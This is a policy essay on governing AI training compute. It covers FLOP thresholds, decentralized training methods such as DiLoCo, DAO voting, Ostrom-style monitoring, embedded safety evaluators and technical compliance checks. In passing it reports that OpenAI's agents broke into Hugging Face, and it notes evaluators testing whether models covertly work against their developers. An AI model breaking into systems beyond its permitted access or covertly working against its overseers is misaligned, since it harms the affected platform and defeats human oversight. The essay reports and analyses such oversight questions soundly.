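Lawmakers have mostly chosen to count training operations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic). *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the main thresholds. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations and adversarial testing for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reports from developers who exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, with penalties of up to $1 million. A US executive order, in effect from October 2023 to January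 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or above 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

None of these rules forbids a training run, so none is a binding restraint. A 2025 proposal by Aaron Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) above 10²³ FLOP. Owners would also have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

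The American order's lower threshold for biological data is a reasonable application of Ostrom's second principle, that rules should fit conditions. A DNA or protein model might help someone make a pathogen even if the model is a thousandth of the size at which a general model becomes worrying, so a single threshold would be wrong for at least one of the two.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that counting operations lets regulators intervene early. They can act on the planned size of a training run before the model exists, whereas a test for dangerous abilities needs a model to test.

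Limits on chips or power are easier to apply from outside because they cover equipment and buildings, and applying them doesn't require knowing what the chips are doing. For the same reason, they also restrict harmless work. The number of chips needed to reach a limit also changes as chips get faster. By Nvidia's published speeds, the newer B200 does a little over twice the work of an H100. A machine with eight B200s therefore equals about 18 H100s and would need registration under the Scher proposal, while a machine with seven would fall just below the threshold.

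Power limits have a similar weakness. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, the research group Epoch AI sketches a single 10-gigawatt training run spread across a dozen sites, thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would draw about 0.8 gigawatts on average, so a cap of 1 gigawatt per site would leave the whole run legal. Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites before they spread training out like this, but a cap would give them a reason to spread out sooner.

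### Why the lines move

*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to train a model of given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. The gap between those figures matters a great deal. Suppose that a run becomes dangerous at 10²⁶ FLOP today. (This starting point is invented.)

| Time from now | Dangerous size if it falls 3× a year | If it falls 60× a year |
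|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

A powerful gaming card that sustained 10¹⁴ operations a second would perform about 3 × 10²¹ in a year. In this example, one card could complete a dangerous run in a year after about nine and a half years of progress at the slow rate, or two and a half at the fast one. According to *The Closing Window*, limits on compute would probably stop being feasible at that point. The fast rate may not last, since three years of it would cut the compute needed by a factor of more than 200,000, but even the slow rate makes a fixed threshold obsolete within a few years.

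Legislators could write a law that lowers its threshold on a schedule, but they would have to guess the rate. If the law divided the threshold by 3 each year when the right factor was 60, the threshold would be 20 times too high after one year and 400 times too high after two. With the opposite error, the law would soon forbid a great deal of harmless research.

Developers are also moving computation from training to inference, the running of a finished model. A model can reason for longer before it answers, or produce many answers and keep the best. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a system that uses these methods may need only 10²⁴ FLOP of training to match an ability that would take 10²⁶ in a model that answers in one pass. Such a system would fall below both the European and Californian thresholds. The existing regimes the paper surveys all base duties on training compute, and none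 on inference compute.

*Beyond Training* reports a list by Pistillo and Villalobos of other ways to get the same result, including fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding a model after training it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, and notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in the original training.

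One possible repair is to count inference as well. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests adding the logarithms of the two kinds of compute, with a weight on each:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

If the weights are equal, a model with a hundredth of the training and a hundred times the inference gets the same score. The paper calls the measure imperfect, and somebody would have to estimate the weights and keep them current. A developer trains a model once, but its users decide how much inference to use on each question, perhaps years later and on their own machines, so a limit that included inference would have to apply wherever the model is run.

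Buterin made a related complaint about cost thresholds. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required safety testing of models that cost more than $100 million to train, or $10 million to fine-tune. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin rejected the common charge that the bill threatened open-source AI, because the thresholds were high enough to exempt nearly everyone. He objected instead that the bill was "overfitted to the present-day situation". Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model, DeepSeek-V3, for a reported $6 million, and with OpenAI's o1, costs were moving from training to inference.

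The $6 million covers only the final training run, not earlier experiments, so it exaggerates the fall in cost. But the point still holds when measured in compute instead of dollars. Rahman puts DeepSeek-V3 at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold. He also cites an Epoch AI estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5, which, if correct, puts OpenAI's flagship model of 2025 below California's threshold.

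*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes Sara Hooker, one of the critics who conclude that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". That seems right about numbers fixed in a statute. The objection is weaker against a threshold that triggers a closer look at a training run, provided someone can change it quickly. In the EU, for example, the European Commission can change the threshold without a full vote of the Parliament.

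A decentralist would see that solution as part of the problem, because the faster a threshold has to change, the more discretion goes to whoever changes it. Ostrom's communities could make rules at meetings because their fish stocks changed slowly. A community that met once a year to set a compute limit might find that the previous year's limit had become 60 times too loose.

### Training without a single building

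Chip counts, power caps and site inspections all rest on the assumption that a large training run happens in one place, which until recently it more or less had to. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that in ordinary training, the chips process a batch of data, make a small improvement to the model's weights (the numbers that determine what it does) and share the change with one another, several times a second, over very fast connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over home internet connections would take 5,000 years.

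Low-communication training gets round this by making the exchanges rare. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. It repeats a cycle:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of local steps, perhaps 500.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the old ones, which gives the direction and distance that its copy has moved.
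4. The sites exchange these differences and average them.
5. Every site applies the averaged change to the old model, so that all the copies are identical again.

If one weight starts at 1.00 and after 500 local steps is 0.90 at one site and 0.96 at another, the differences are 0.10 and 0.04. They average 0.07, so plain averaging would set the shared weight to 0.93. DiLoCo also applies momentum, which carries a weight further in a direction it has been moving for several rounds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, reports that adding momentum greatly improves on plain averaging.

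The saving is easy to work out. A model with 10 billion weights, at 2 bytes each, takes up 20 GB. If a site sent all of that after every step, it would send 20 GB a step. If it sends it once every 500 steps, the average is

20 GB ÷ 500 = 40 MB a step

At 100 megabits a second, roughly the speed of a good home connection, sending 20 GB takes about 27 minutes. If each step takes 10 seconds to compute and the chips exchange data every 500 steps, they compute for about 83 minutes between exchanges and are busy about three quarters of the time. If they exchanged data after every step, they would be busy less than 1 percent of the time.

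The 20 GB still goes out all at once, so the peak rate is higher than the average. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into pieces and sends them at different times while the chips keep computing. If the model in the example were ideally divided into 500 pieces, the chips would send 40 MB during each step. That would take about 3 of the step's 10 seconds, so the chips would hardly have to wait. Developers can also compress what they send.

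When machines training a model together exchange updates less often, their copies of the model drift further apart. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) measured the effect with eight machines on connections of 100 megabits a second. The chips were busy 36 percent of the time with an exchange every 100 steps, 74 percent with one every 500, and 85 percent with one every 1,000. But perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 18.7 to 22.7 and then 28.2. The original DiLoCo experiments found only slightly worse results at 500 steps, so the effect seems to depend heavily on the set-up. Adding sites also makes training less efficient. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the compute, and extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre for the same result.

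*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two groups that want this technology, large companies that link several of their own data centres and communities that pool machines over the internet. The companies have a reason unrelated to regulation, which is that when thousands of chips work in lockstep, one failure can stop them all. The Google team simulated 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year. A single synchronized system did useful work 40 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for 16 groups that exchanged updates loosely. Companies will therefore probably keep improving these methods regardless of compute limits, and anyone who wants to avoid a limit can use the published results. Rahman's modelling suggests that a well-funded developer could already exceed current thresholds using clusters too small to be covered by any proposed registration rule.

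### How large the public runs have become

The public runs show what people can do without a big data centre when they aren't hiding. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest. About 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight B200 chips, trained a model with 72 billion weights on 1.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Anyone with the hardware could join or leave, and at least 70 took part in total. In each cycle, participants computed for 20 minutes and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed by a factor of more than 146, so the chips were busy about 94.5 percent of the time.

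A common rule of thumb is that a training run takes six operations per weight per token. The table shows the results of applying this rule to three internet runs, beside Rahman's estimates for two OpenAI models.

| Model | Where it was trained | Weights | Tokens | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
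| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 | Data centre | – | – | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-5 | Data centre | – | – | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |

Covenant-72B used about 140 times less compute than the estimate for GPT-5, and some frontier runs are larger than GPT-5's. Epoch AI estimated that the biggest training runs over the internet in 2025 used about 1,000 times less compute than Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released that year. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent and Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre and released in 2023, scored 65.6. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled. *ImportAI 449* judged that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

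Other claims to the record need care. The blockchain company 0G Labs (2026) says it trained a model with 107 billion weights in July 2025, eight months before Covenant-72B became news. But the size of a run depends on the amount of data as well as the number of weights, and when 0G Labs made the announcement, it was only beginning a public retraining that outsiders could verify. In the most radical experiment so far, the company Pluralis trained a smaller model, with 8 billion weights, on thousands of mixed processors, including gaming cards. The run took place in June 2026, according to Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an enthusiastic opinion article that describes it.

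Epoch AI found that the largest decentralized training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about 5-fold for frontier training. It doubted that bandwidth would stop this growth soon and thought the harder problem was collecting enough chips. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, is the largest pool of donated computing so far. At its peak, it could have done a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network uses about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. From these comparisons, Epoch AI concluded that decentralized training networks have room to grow 30- to 3,000-fold but will not catch up with the frontier this decade.

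Growth may already be slowing. Compute rose about eightfold between the INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B runs, which their developers reported in December 2024 and March 2026. That is well below 20-fold a year.

Decentralized runs can matter for a limit without reaching the frontier, though. A pool the size of Folding@home would pass the European threshold, and Covenant-72B already used about half of the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the Scher proposal would ban training. If only frontier models are dangerous, these networks are years away from training one, and a limit on large data centres would still cover nearly all dangerous training. But if the size at which models become dangerous keeps falling, decentralized runs could reach it sooner as they grow.

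### Who belongs to the community

Ostrom's third principle gives the people affected by the rules a say in making them. Garrido-Merchán thinks this principle separates a commons most sharply from a firm, whose owners set the rules, and from a regulator, which works under statute. In a fishery, the people bound by the rules are also the people exposed to the damage, so it hardly matters which of the two "affected" means. The distinction matters a great deal for compute, because the rules would bind developers and data centre owners while the danger falls on everyone. A council of AI developers that voted on its own training limit would satisfy the principle as Ostrom worded it but leave out nearly everyone at risk.

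Such a council might also choose a bad limit, because developers would be considering their own interests rather than how much risk the public will accept. Those just above a proposed threshold would want to raise it. The leaders might prefer a low one if it let them keep the models they had already trained and stopped anyone else from catching up.

Lowering the threshold would change who the limit affects. A limit at 10²⁶ FLOP directly concerns a handful of companies. Requiring registration at 16 H100s would bring in universities and small firms, and a rule that covered single gaming cards would bring in millions of households. Rules that a few companies had agreed among themselves would then bind people who had no vote on them.

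Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, yet he points out that governments by default exempt their own militaries, and companies that work closely with them, from safety rules. A boundary that left them out would be like a fishing limit that exempted the largest boats. Buterin turns first to legal liability, which avoids having to draw a numerical line, but he concedes that it does not cover militaries either.

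Giving outsiders a vote wouldn't necessarily make limits stricter. People who bear the risk of AI also stand to gain from it, and someone with an incurable disease may accept more risk for faster medical research than a healthy person would. The argument for including outsiders is that the trade-off is theirs to make, and that developers have an incentive to misjudge it.

### How token voting has worked

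Advocates of decentralization have already built organizations that make rules without a central authority, and researchers have measured who makes those rules. A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) keeps its rules in programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. Members usually vote with tokens that anyone can buy, and more tokens mean more votes.

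Votes in DAOs are generally concentrated in few hands. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) cites five empirical studies that agree on this, and *Blockchain Governance* (2024) found high concentration in all four of the large DAOs it examined. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) describes research that found that, in most DAOs, three voting wallets held more than half of the voting power members used.

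Turnout is low as well. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) collects several estimates. One study found that participation had fallen over time to between 1 and 2 percent of eligible voters. Another put the average at 6.3 percent, compared with 70 to 80 percent in traditional corporations, though large investment funds cast many of the corporate votes. In Uniswap and Compound, two major financial DAOs, members voted with less than 10 percent of the tokens on average.

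Low turnout gives large token holders even more power. If people vote with only 10 percent of the tokens, anyone who holds a little over 5 percent of the total can decide the result. A developer who wanted to loosen a compute limit could buy that share instead of persuading the community.

Some evidence is more encouraging. *Slaying the Dragon* also cites a study of 872 DAOs in which founders, developers and other insiders had enough votes on average to decide alone in 7.54 percent of cases, or about 66 organizations. In the rest, they needed someone else's support. *Future of Algorithmic Organization* (Sharma and Wang, 2024) studied 100 DAOs and found that power was more evenly spread in those with more grassroots participation. This is a correlation, and part of it may be arithmetic, since votes spread out when more people cast them, but it at least suggests that concentration is not inevitable.

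The network behind Covenant-72B has had its own dispute over who is in charge. Participants coordinated their work through Bittensor, a blockchain that pays people in tokens for contributing compute. In April 2026, weeks after publishing the model, its builder, Covenant AI, left Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant AI accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of taking "punitive actions" and said that he retained authority over the whole network. This is only one side's account, but if it is accurate, a network whose chips belonged to many independent people still had a single gatekeeper.

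DAOs are an imperfect test of Ostrom's ideas because most of them ignore her principles. The fishers she studied became members by living in a place and depending on its fish, and they could not buy their neighbours' votes. A few DAOs, such as the Token Engineering Commons, explicitly model themselves on her principles, but published figures on their turnout and voting concentration are scarce. The evidence does undermine the hope that putting decisions on a blockchain will by itself spread power widely.

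### Delegates, panels and one vote each

Defenders of these organizations reply that such faults come from particular voting systems, which people can change. The most common change is delegation, in which people who have no time to study proposals lend their votes to someone who does. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) finds that delegation raises turnout in theory but often worsens inequality in practice, and that delegates do not always share the interests of the people they vote for. The paper investigates matching members with delegates who hold similar views, much as the German website Wahl-O-Mat matches voters with parties. Better matching might make delegates more representative of token holders, but it would not help people who hold no tokens, who are most of those at risk from AI.

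One person, one vote would deal with purchased votes, but the system has to verify that each account belongs to a different person. Otherwise someone with 100 wallets has 100 votes. Requiring identity documents would solve this but sacrifice the privacy that many decentralists want. Buterin reports progress on using cryptographic proofs to show that a person holds a valid government identity document without revealing whose it is. The scheme still relies on governments to issue the documents, and some governments might issue too many or refuse them to opponents.

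Even a fair vote might draw few voters, because the difference between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP means nothing to most people. A citizen panel is meant to avoid this. Its members are drawn at random from the public and given time, pay and expert advice. The panel can be fairly small. If 60 percent of the public favoured a stricter limit, a random panel of 100 would have a majority for it about 97 times out of 100. Nobody can buy a seat, and members need not own any chips. The panel would also provide the broad public deliberation that Stern wanted for global risks.

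Whoever convenes a panel chooses its question and experts, so a single world panel would give one convener control over both. Several countries could convene separate panels on the same question, which is closer to what Ostrom had in mind. A threshold that most of the panels supported would not depend on any one convener, and the panels could meet again each year as the technology changed. However, they could not make developers comply, and they would not know whether developers had complied unless someone could see what the chips were computing.

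## Monitoring by users instead of a central inspector

Someone has to check that developers are keeping to a limit on compute. The obvious candidate is an inspectorate with the right to enter any data centre, but decentralists distrust such bodies. In long-lived commons, the users did most of the checking themselves, with very little effort.

Users monitored one another, although theorists had expected each of them to leave the job to somebody else. Watching a neighbour takes time and may start a quarrel, while everyone shares the benefit if he stops cheating. Ostrom (1990) reasoned that either monitoring was less burdensome than the theorists assumed or the monitors were getting something out of it, and found that both were true.

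### Why watching was cheap

In Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people, a rule from 1517 forbids any citizen to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than he can feed over the winter. His neighbours know roughly how much hay his meadows yield, so he can't easily exaggerate his quota. The cows all go up the mountain together, and someone has to count them anyway because each family's share of the summer's cheese depends on how many it sent, so a family that hid a cow from the count would lose that cow's share of the cheese.

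Monitoring takes even less effort when farmers irrigate in turns, because it requires no time beyond what they already spend irrigating. Farmers near the Spanish city of Valencia have shared canals under written rules since at least 1435. When water is short, as it usually is, it passes along each canal in a fixed order. A farmer opens his gate when the water arrives, takes what his crops need and closes the gate. The next farmer is already waiting, because otherwise he could miss his turn and have to wait for the next round. He would like to start early and the farmer ahead of him would like to finish late, but each is there to stop the other.

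The canals also have paid guards, called ditch-riders, who work for an elected official. The farmers elect him every two or three years, and he must farm land on the same canal. Anyone with a complaint against a neighbour, a guard or the official himself can take it to a water court that meets every Thursday outside the cathedral.

Books of fines survive from Castellón, a similar system, for 1443 and 1486. Guards brought about two thirds of the cases and farmers brought the rest. Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 irrigators had some 25 chances each to steal water in a year, or 25,000 in all, and the books record about 200 thefts, a rate of 0.8 percent. The guards must have missed some, but even if they missed three for every one they caught, the rate would be only about 3 percent.

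Farmers also benefited from watching each other. Most would obey the rules only as long as the others did, so a farmer who looked up the canal and saw no violations learned that he wasn't foolish to obey them himself.

The evidence that monitoring improves results is reasonably good, though not experimental. In the review by Cox and colleagues, monitors who answered to the users were present in nearly all the successes and almost none of the failures. *Successfully Governing the Commons* (Trawick 2001) describes a village in the Peruvian Andes that distributes scarce water efficiently and with little conflict. Trawick attributes this to equity and transparency, which give people a strong incentive to obey the rules. We can't tell from one village how much each contributed, and people may obey simply because they resent fair rules less.

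Monitoring by users can also fail, and two of Ostrom's Japanese cases raise problems for applying it to AI. During the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone in one village was cutting wood illegally, and the inspectors kept quiet out of sympathy. They were right that the emergency would pass and the forest would survive. AI developers who all felt forced to break a limit might also overlook one another's violations, with less justification. In the village of Shiwa, a drought made water so valuable that people could not trust even the guards, so all the men patrolled the dikes together every night. Ostrom uses Shiwa to show that compliance must be total when a single infraction could do enough harm, and a limit on catastrophic risk resembles that case more than it resembles an ordinary year in Valencia.

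### Who stands at the next gate

An AI developer has no neighbour waiting beside it for the water. Several groups have part of what the next farmer has, though.

| Possible monitor | Reason to watch | What it can see | Reason to look away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival developers | A cheat gets ahead of them | Finished models, hiring, purchases | They may want to cheat too |
| Cloud providers | Liability, if the law imposes it | Customers, chips in use, electricity | They earn more when customers compute more |
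| Chip makers | Liability, if the law imposes it | The first buyer of each chip | They earn more when they sell more |
| Staff | They share the danger | Nearly everything | Pay, shares and fear of dismissal |
| Neighbouring states | Military and economic fear | Large buildings, power use, chip imports | They may have projects of their own |
| Outside evaluators | Their purpose and reputation | Whatever the developer shows them | They want to be invited back |

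In Valencia, the farmer who loses most from a water theft is also best placed to see it. In AI, rivals and foreign governments have the strongest motives to monitor a developer but see the least of what happens inside it. Staff and suppliers can see more, but they depend on the developer for their income.

Rival AI developers have inspected each other at least once. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI reported the results of running their own safety tests on each other's public models with some safeguards relaxed. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-5, was not yet available during the testing. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* adds that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access soon after the testing in a dispute over terms of use, which both companies called unrelated. The exercise was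 useful, but rivals can learn little from a finished model about how much compute went into it, and nothing about a run still in progress.

Staff would be the best monitors if they could talk freely. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. Whoever is right, the incentives are the reverse of those in Valencia, where a guard risks his job by failing to report a theft.

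### The promise of embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators had been testing AI models for years, mostly from a distance and on the developers' terms. For example, the nonprofit METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published (METR, 2026).

In September 2026 the two companies promised much more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, quickly promised the same. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could watch models develop during training, follow the decisions about them and talk directly to staff. They could also check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, and report incidents. At the end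 of the month six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, the large consulting firm Accenture, was awkward because the two companies already ran a joint business group and Anthropic would pay Accenture directly for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports this alongside an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access, and that Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging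 Face, the AI platform that OpenAI's agents had broken into that July. Because it has itself suffered such a break-in, Hugging Face is about as close as AI has come to a farmer who monitors a neighbour's use of shared irrigation water.

Meanwhile, the companies and evaluators were arguing about who would control the reports. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be free of it. Anthropic replied that its previous evaluators controlled their own conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

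METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, assessing how much AI was speeding up AI research. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of their report, says that METR could publish its overall conclusions freely but that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public would therefore have to rely on METR's judgment far more than was ideal.

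OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It named four assessors.

| Assessor | What it will examine | A restriction on it |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
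| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

These terms fall short of the September promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce will have six weeks, starting in early December, and OpenAI had to approve the people Transluce sent. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but points out that the assessors cannot read the company's internal messages and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI defends the terms in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), saying that no standards exist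 yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

The evaluators did win some useful rights. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, will report publicly which requests for access OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of Apollo's work. From these disclosures, readers will at least know roughly how much information is being withheld.

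Time and staff are short as well. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site in total. There was so much material that they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

### Making the guards independent

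The farmers in Valencia also pay the people who watch them, so payment alone doesn't make an evaluator weak. But the farmers pay together, and no single farmer can choose the guard for his own stretch of canal, keep the guard away from part of it or edit the guard's report. An AI developer can do some version of each with its evaluator.

Developers could copy the Spanish farmers more closely by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the evaluators. Murcia, south of Valencia, has a method that might work for this. It draws a new water court every month from two bowls containing the names of canal officials, so that no canal controls the judges. Drawing evaluation teams by lot from an approved list would stop a developer from choosing a friendly team, although someone would still have to approve the list.

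This would not fully satisfy Stern, who wanted the monitors of a global commons to be independent of its main users and to answer to everyone affected. Evaluators whom the developers employed jointly would be hard for one developer to corrupt, but they might still go easy on the whole industry, as the inspectors did in the Japanese village. Evaluators who answered only to the public would avoid this, but they would know less, and developers would have more reason to hide things from them. It is probably best to have both kinds, since rival developers are good at suspecting one another and outsiders are better placed to notice when all the developers have become lax.

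A compute limit would be easier for evaluators to check than model behavior, which most current evaluations try to predict. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to learn much from a test beyond the specific settings it covers. Evaluators could check a compute limit by counting operations, without predicting behavior. But Anthropic mentions compute as an example of commercially sensitive information that it can't share publicly, so a good check would let outsiders confirm that a developer is within the limit without seeing its compute figures.

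### Five technical checks

Engineers have proposed several ways to check compute without relying on anyone's word. They differ widely in how close they are to use.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Serial numbers, owners, sites, transfers | A list of clusters large enough to matter | Simple bookkeeping, but no worldwide register |
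| Location by signal delay | A signed reply from the chip and the time it took | A maximum distance from a known server | Workable with existing networks, not yet a general requirement |
| Signed workload records | Counts of work that each chip signs | A log that reveals later changes | Chips can sign some facts about themselves, but there is no agreed record of training |
| Recomputation of samples | Saved copies of the model, data and settings | A match or mismatch for each sample | Research, not routine for the largest models |
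| Zero-knowledge proof | Private records and a public claim about them | Proof that the claim is true, and nothing more | Practical for simple sums, far too slow for a whole large training run |

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would begin with a worldwide register of chips, a chain of custody for each chip and identity checks on buyers. The chain of custody could work rather like irrigation by turns. If a seller remains answerable for a chip until the buyer signs for it, the seller will want the signature, and the buyer won't sign for chips that never arrived. The main difficulty is political, because the register would be incomplete unless every country contributed to it. It would also have to cover chips that companies have already bought.

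A register lists where chips ought to be, and signal delay can test whether they are there. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so in 10 milliseconds it covers

200,000 km/s × 0.010 s = 2,000 km

That distance covers the round trip, so the chip can be at most 1,000 km away. It is probably closer, because cables bend and equipment adds delay. A cautious inspector might use the speed of light in a vacuum instead, which raises the limit to 1,500 km.

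A quick reply is good evidence that the chip is near the server, but a slow reply proves very little because a slow network can also cause the delay. The area within 1,000 km of Frankfurt includes London, Warsaw and Rome, so one measurement may identify the chip's continent but not its country. Using several servers narrows the area, and a reply within 1 millisecond would place the chip within 100 km of the server that received it. The method also depends on the key staying inside the right chip, and it doesn't show what the chip is doing.

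Signed workload records would help auditors check owners' declarations. Each chip, or a device attached to it, would count the chip's work and sign the count at regular intervals, linking each entry to the one before so that nobody could change an old one undetected. An auditor could then compare the total with what the registered chips can do. For example, 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's top speed, perform roughly 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, which is the European threshold. An owner who declared only half of that would have to show that the chips had been idle or busy with something else. Törbel's rule works similarly, since a man's hay limits the number of cows he can plausibly claim.

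Newer data-centre chips can already sign statements about their own identity and software. Producing a count that hostile governments would trust is harder, because those governments would have to trust the counter's design and the factory that made it.

Recomputation tests whether training happened as the developer declared. During the run, the developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals and publishes a fingerprint of each, a short code that would change if anyone altered the copy. Afterwards, the auditor randomly picks some of the segments between copies. For each segment, the auditor loads the starting copy, repeats the training with the same data and settings, and checks that the result matches the next copy.

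The auditor needs only a few samples to catch widespread cheating. If 5 percent of the segments are false, each sample has a 95 percent chance of missing them, so the chance that 60 samples find at least one is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.954

or about 95 percent. The result is almost the same whether the run has 10,000 segments or a million. With 10,000, the auditor repeats 0.6 percent of the work. For a run of 10²⁵ operations that comes to 6 × 10²², as much as the whole of INTELLECT-1, so auditors would need a respectable cluster of their own.

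Rare cheating is much harder to find. If 1 percent of the segments are false, the auditor needs about 300 samples for the same confidence, and if only one segment out of a total of 10,000 is false, the auditor has to check 9,500. Five percent of a run of 10²⁵ operations is 5 × 10²³, slightly more than it took to train Covenant-72B. Sixty samples would therefore be plenty for enforcing a limit of 10²⁵, but rather few for the 10²⁴ limit that Scher and colleagues proposed.

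Exact matches are also hard to get, because chips round off numbers and the order in which they add them can slightly change the result. The auditor has to accept small differences, but not too much. Recomputation also normally gives the auditor the model and its training data, which are among the things developers most want to keep secret.

### Proving compliance and nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof is a way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why. For a compute limit it could work as follows:

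1. The developer and its monitors agree on a statement, such as "the signed counts for this month add up to less than 10²⁵".
2. The developer publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the counts without disclosing them, rather like putting them in a sealed envelope.
3. The developer's computer uses the hidden counts to produce a proof that they carry valid signatures from registered chips and that their sum is below the limit.
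4. Anyone can run a quick program that accepts or rejects the proof, and learns nothing else about the counts.

It is feasible to prove that a sum is below a limit without revealing the sum. Some cryptocurrencies use related proofs to hide the size of payments while showing that nobody has created money from nothing. Proving that an entire training run followed certain rules is much harder, because producing the proof takes vastly more computation than the training itself. Researchers have done it only for small networks. In the near future, a practical system would probably combine signed records with a simple proof about their total.

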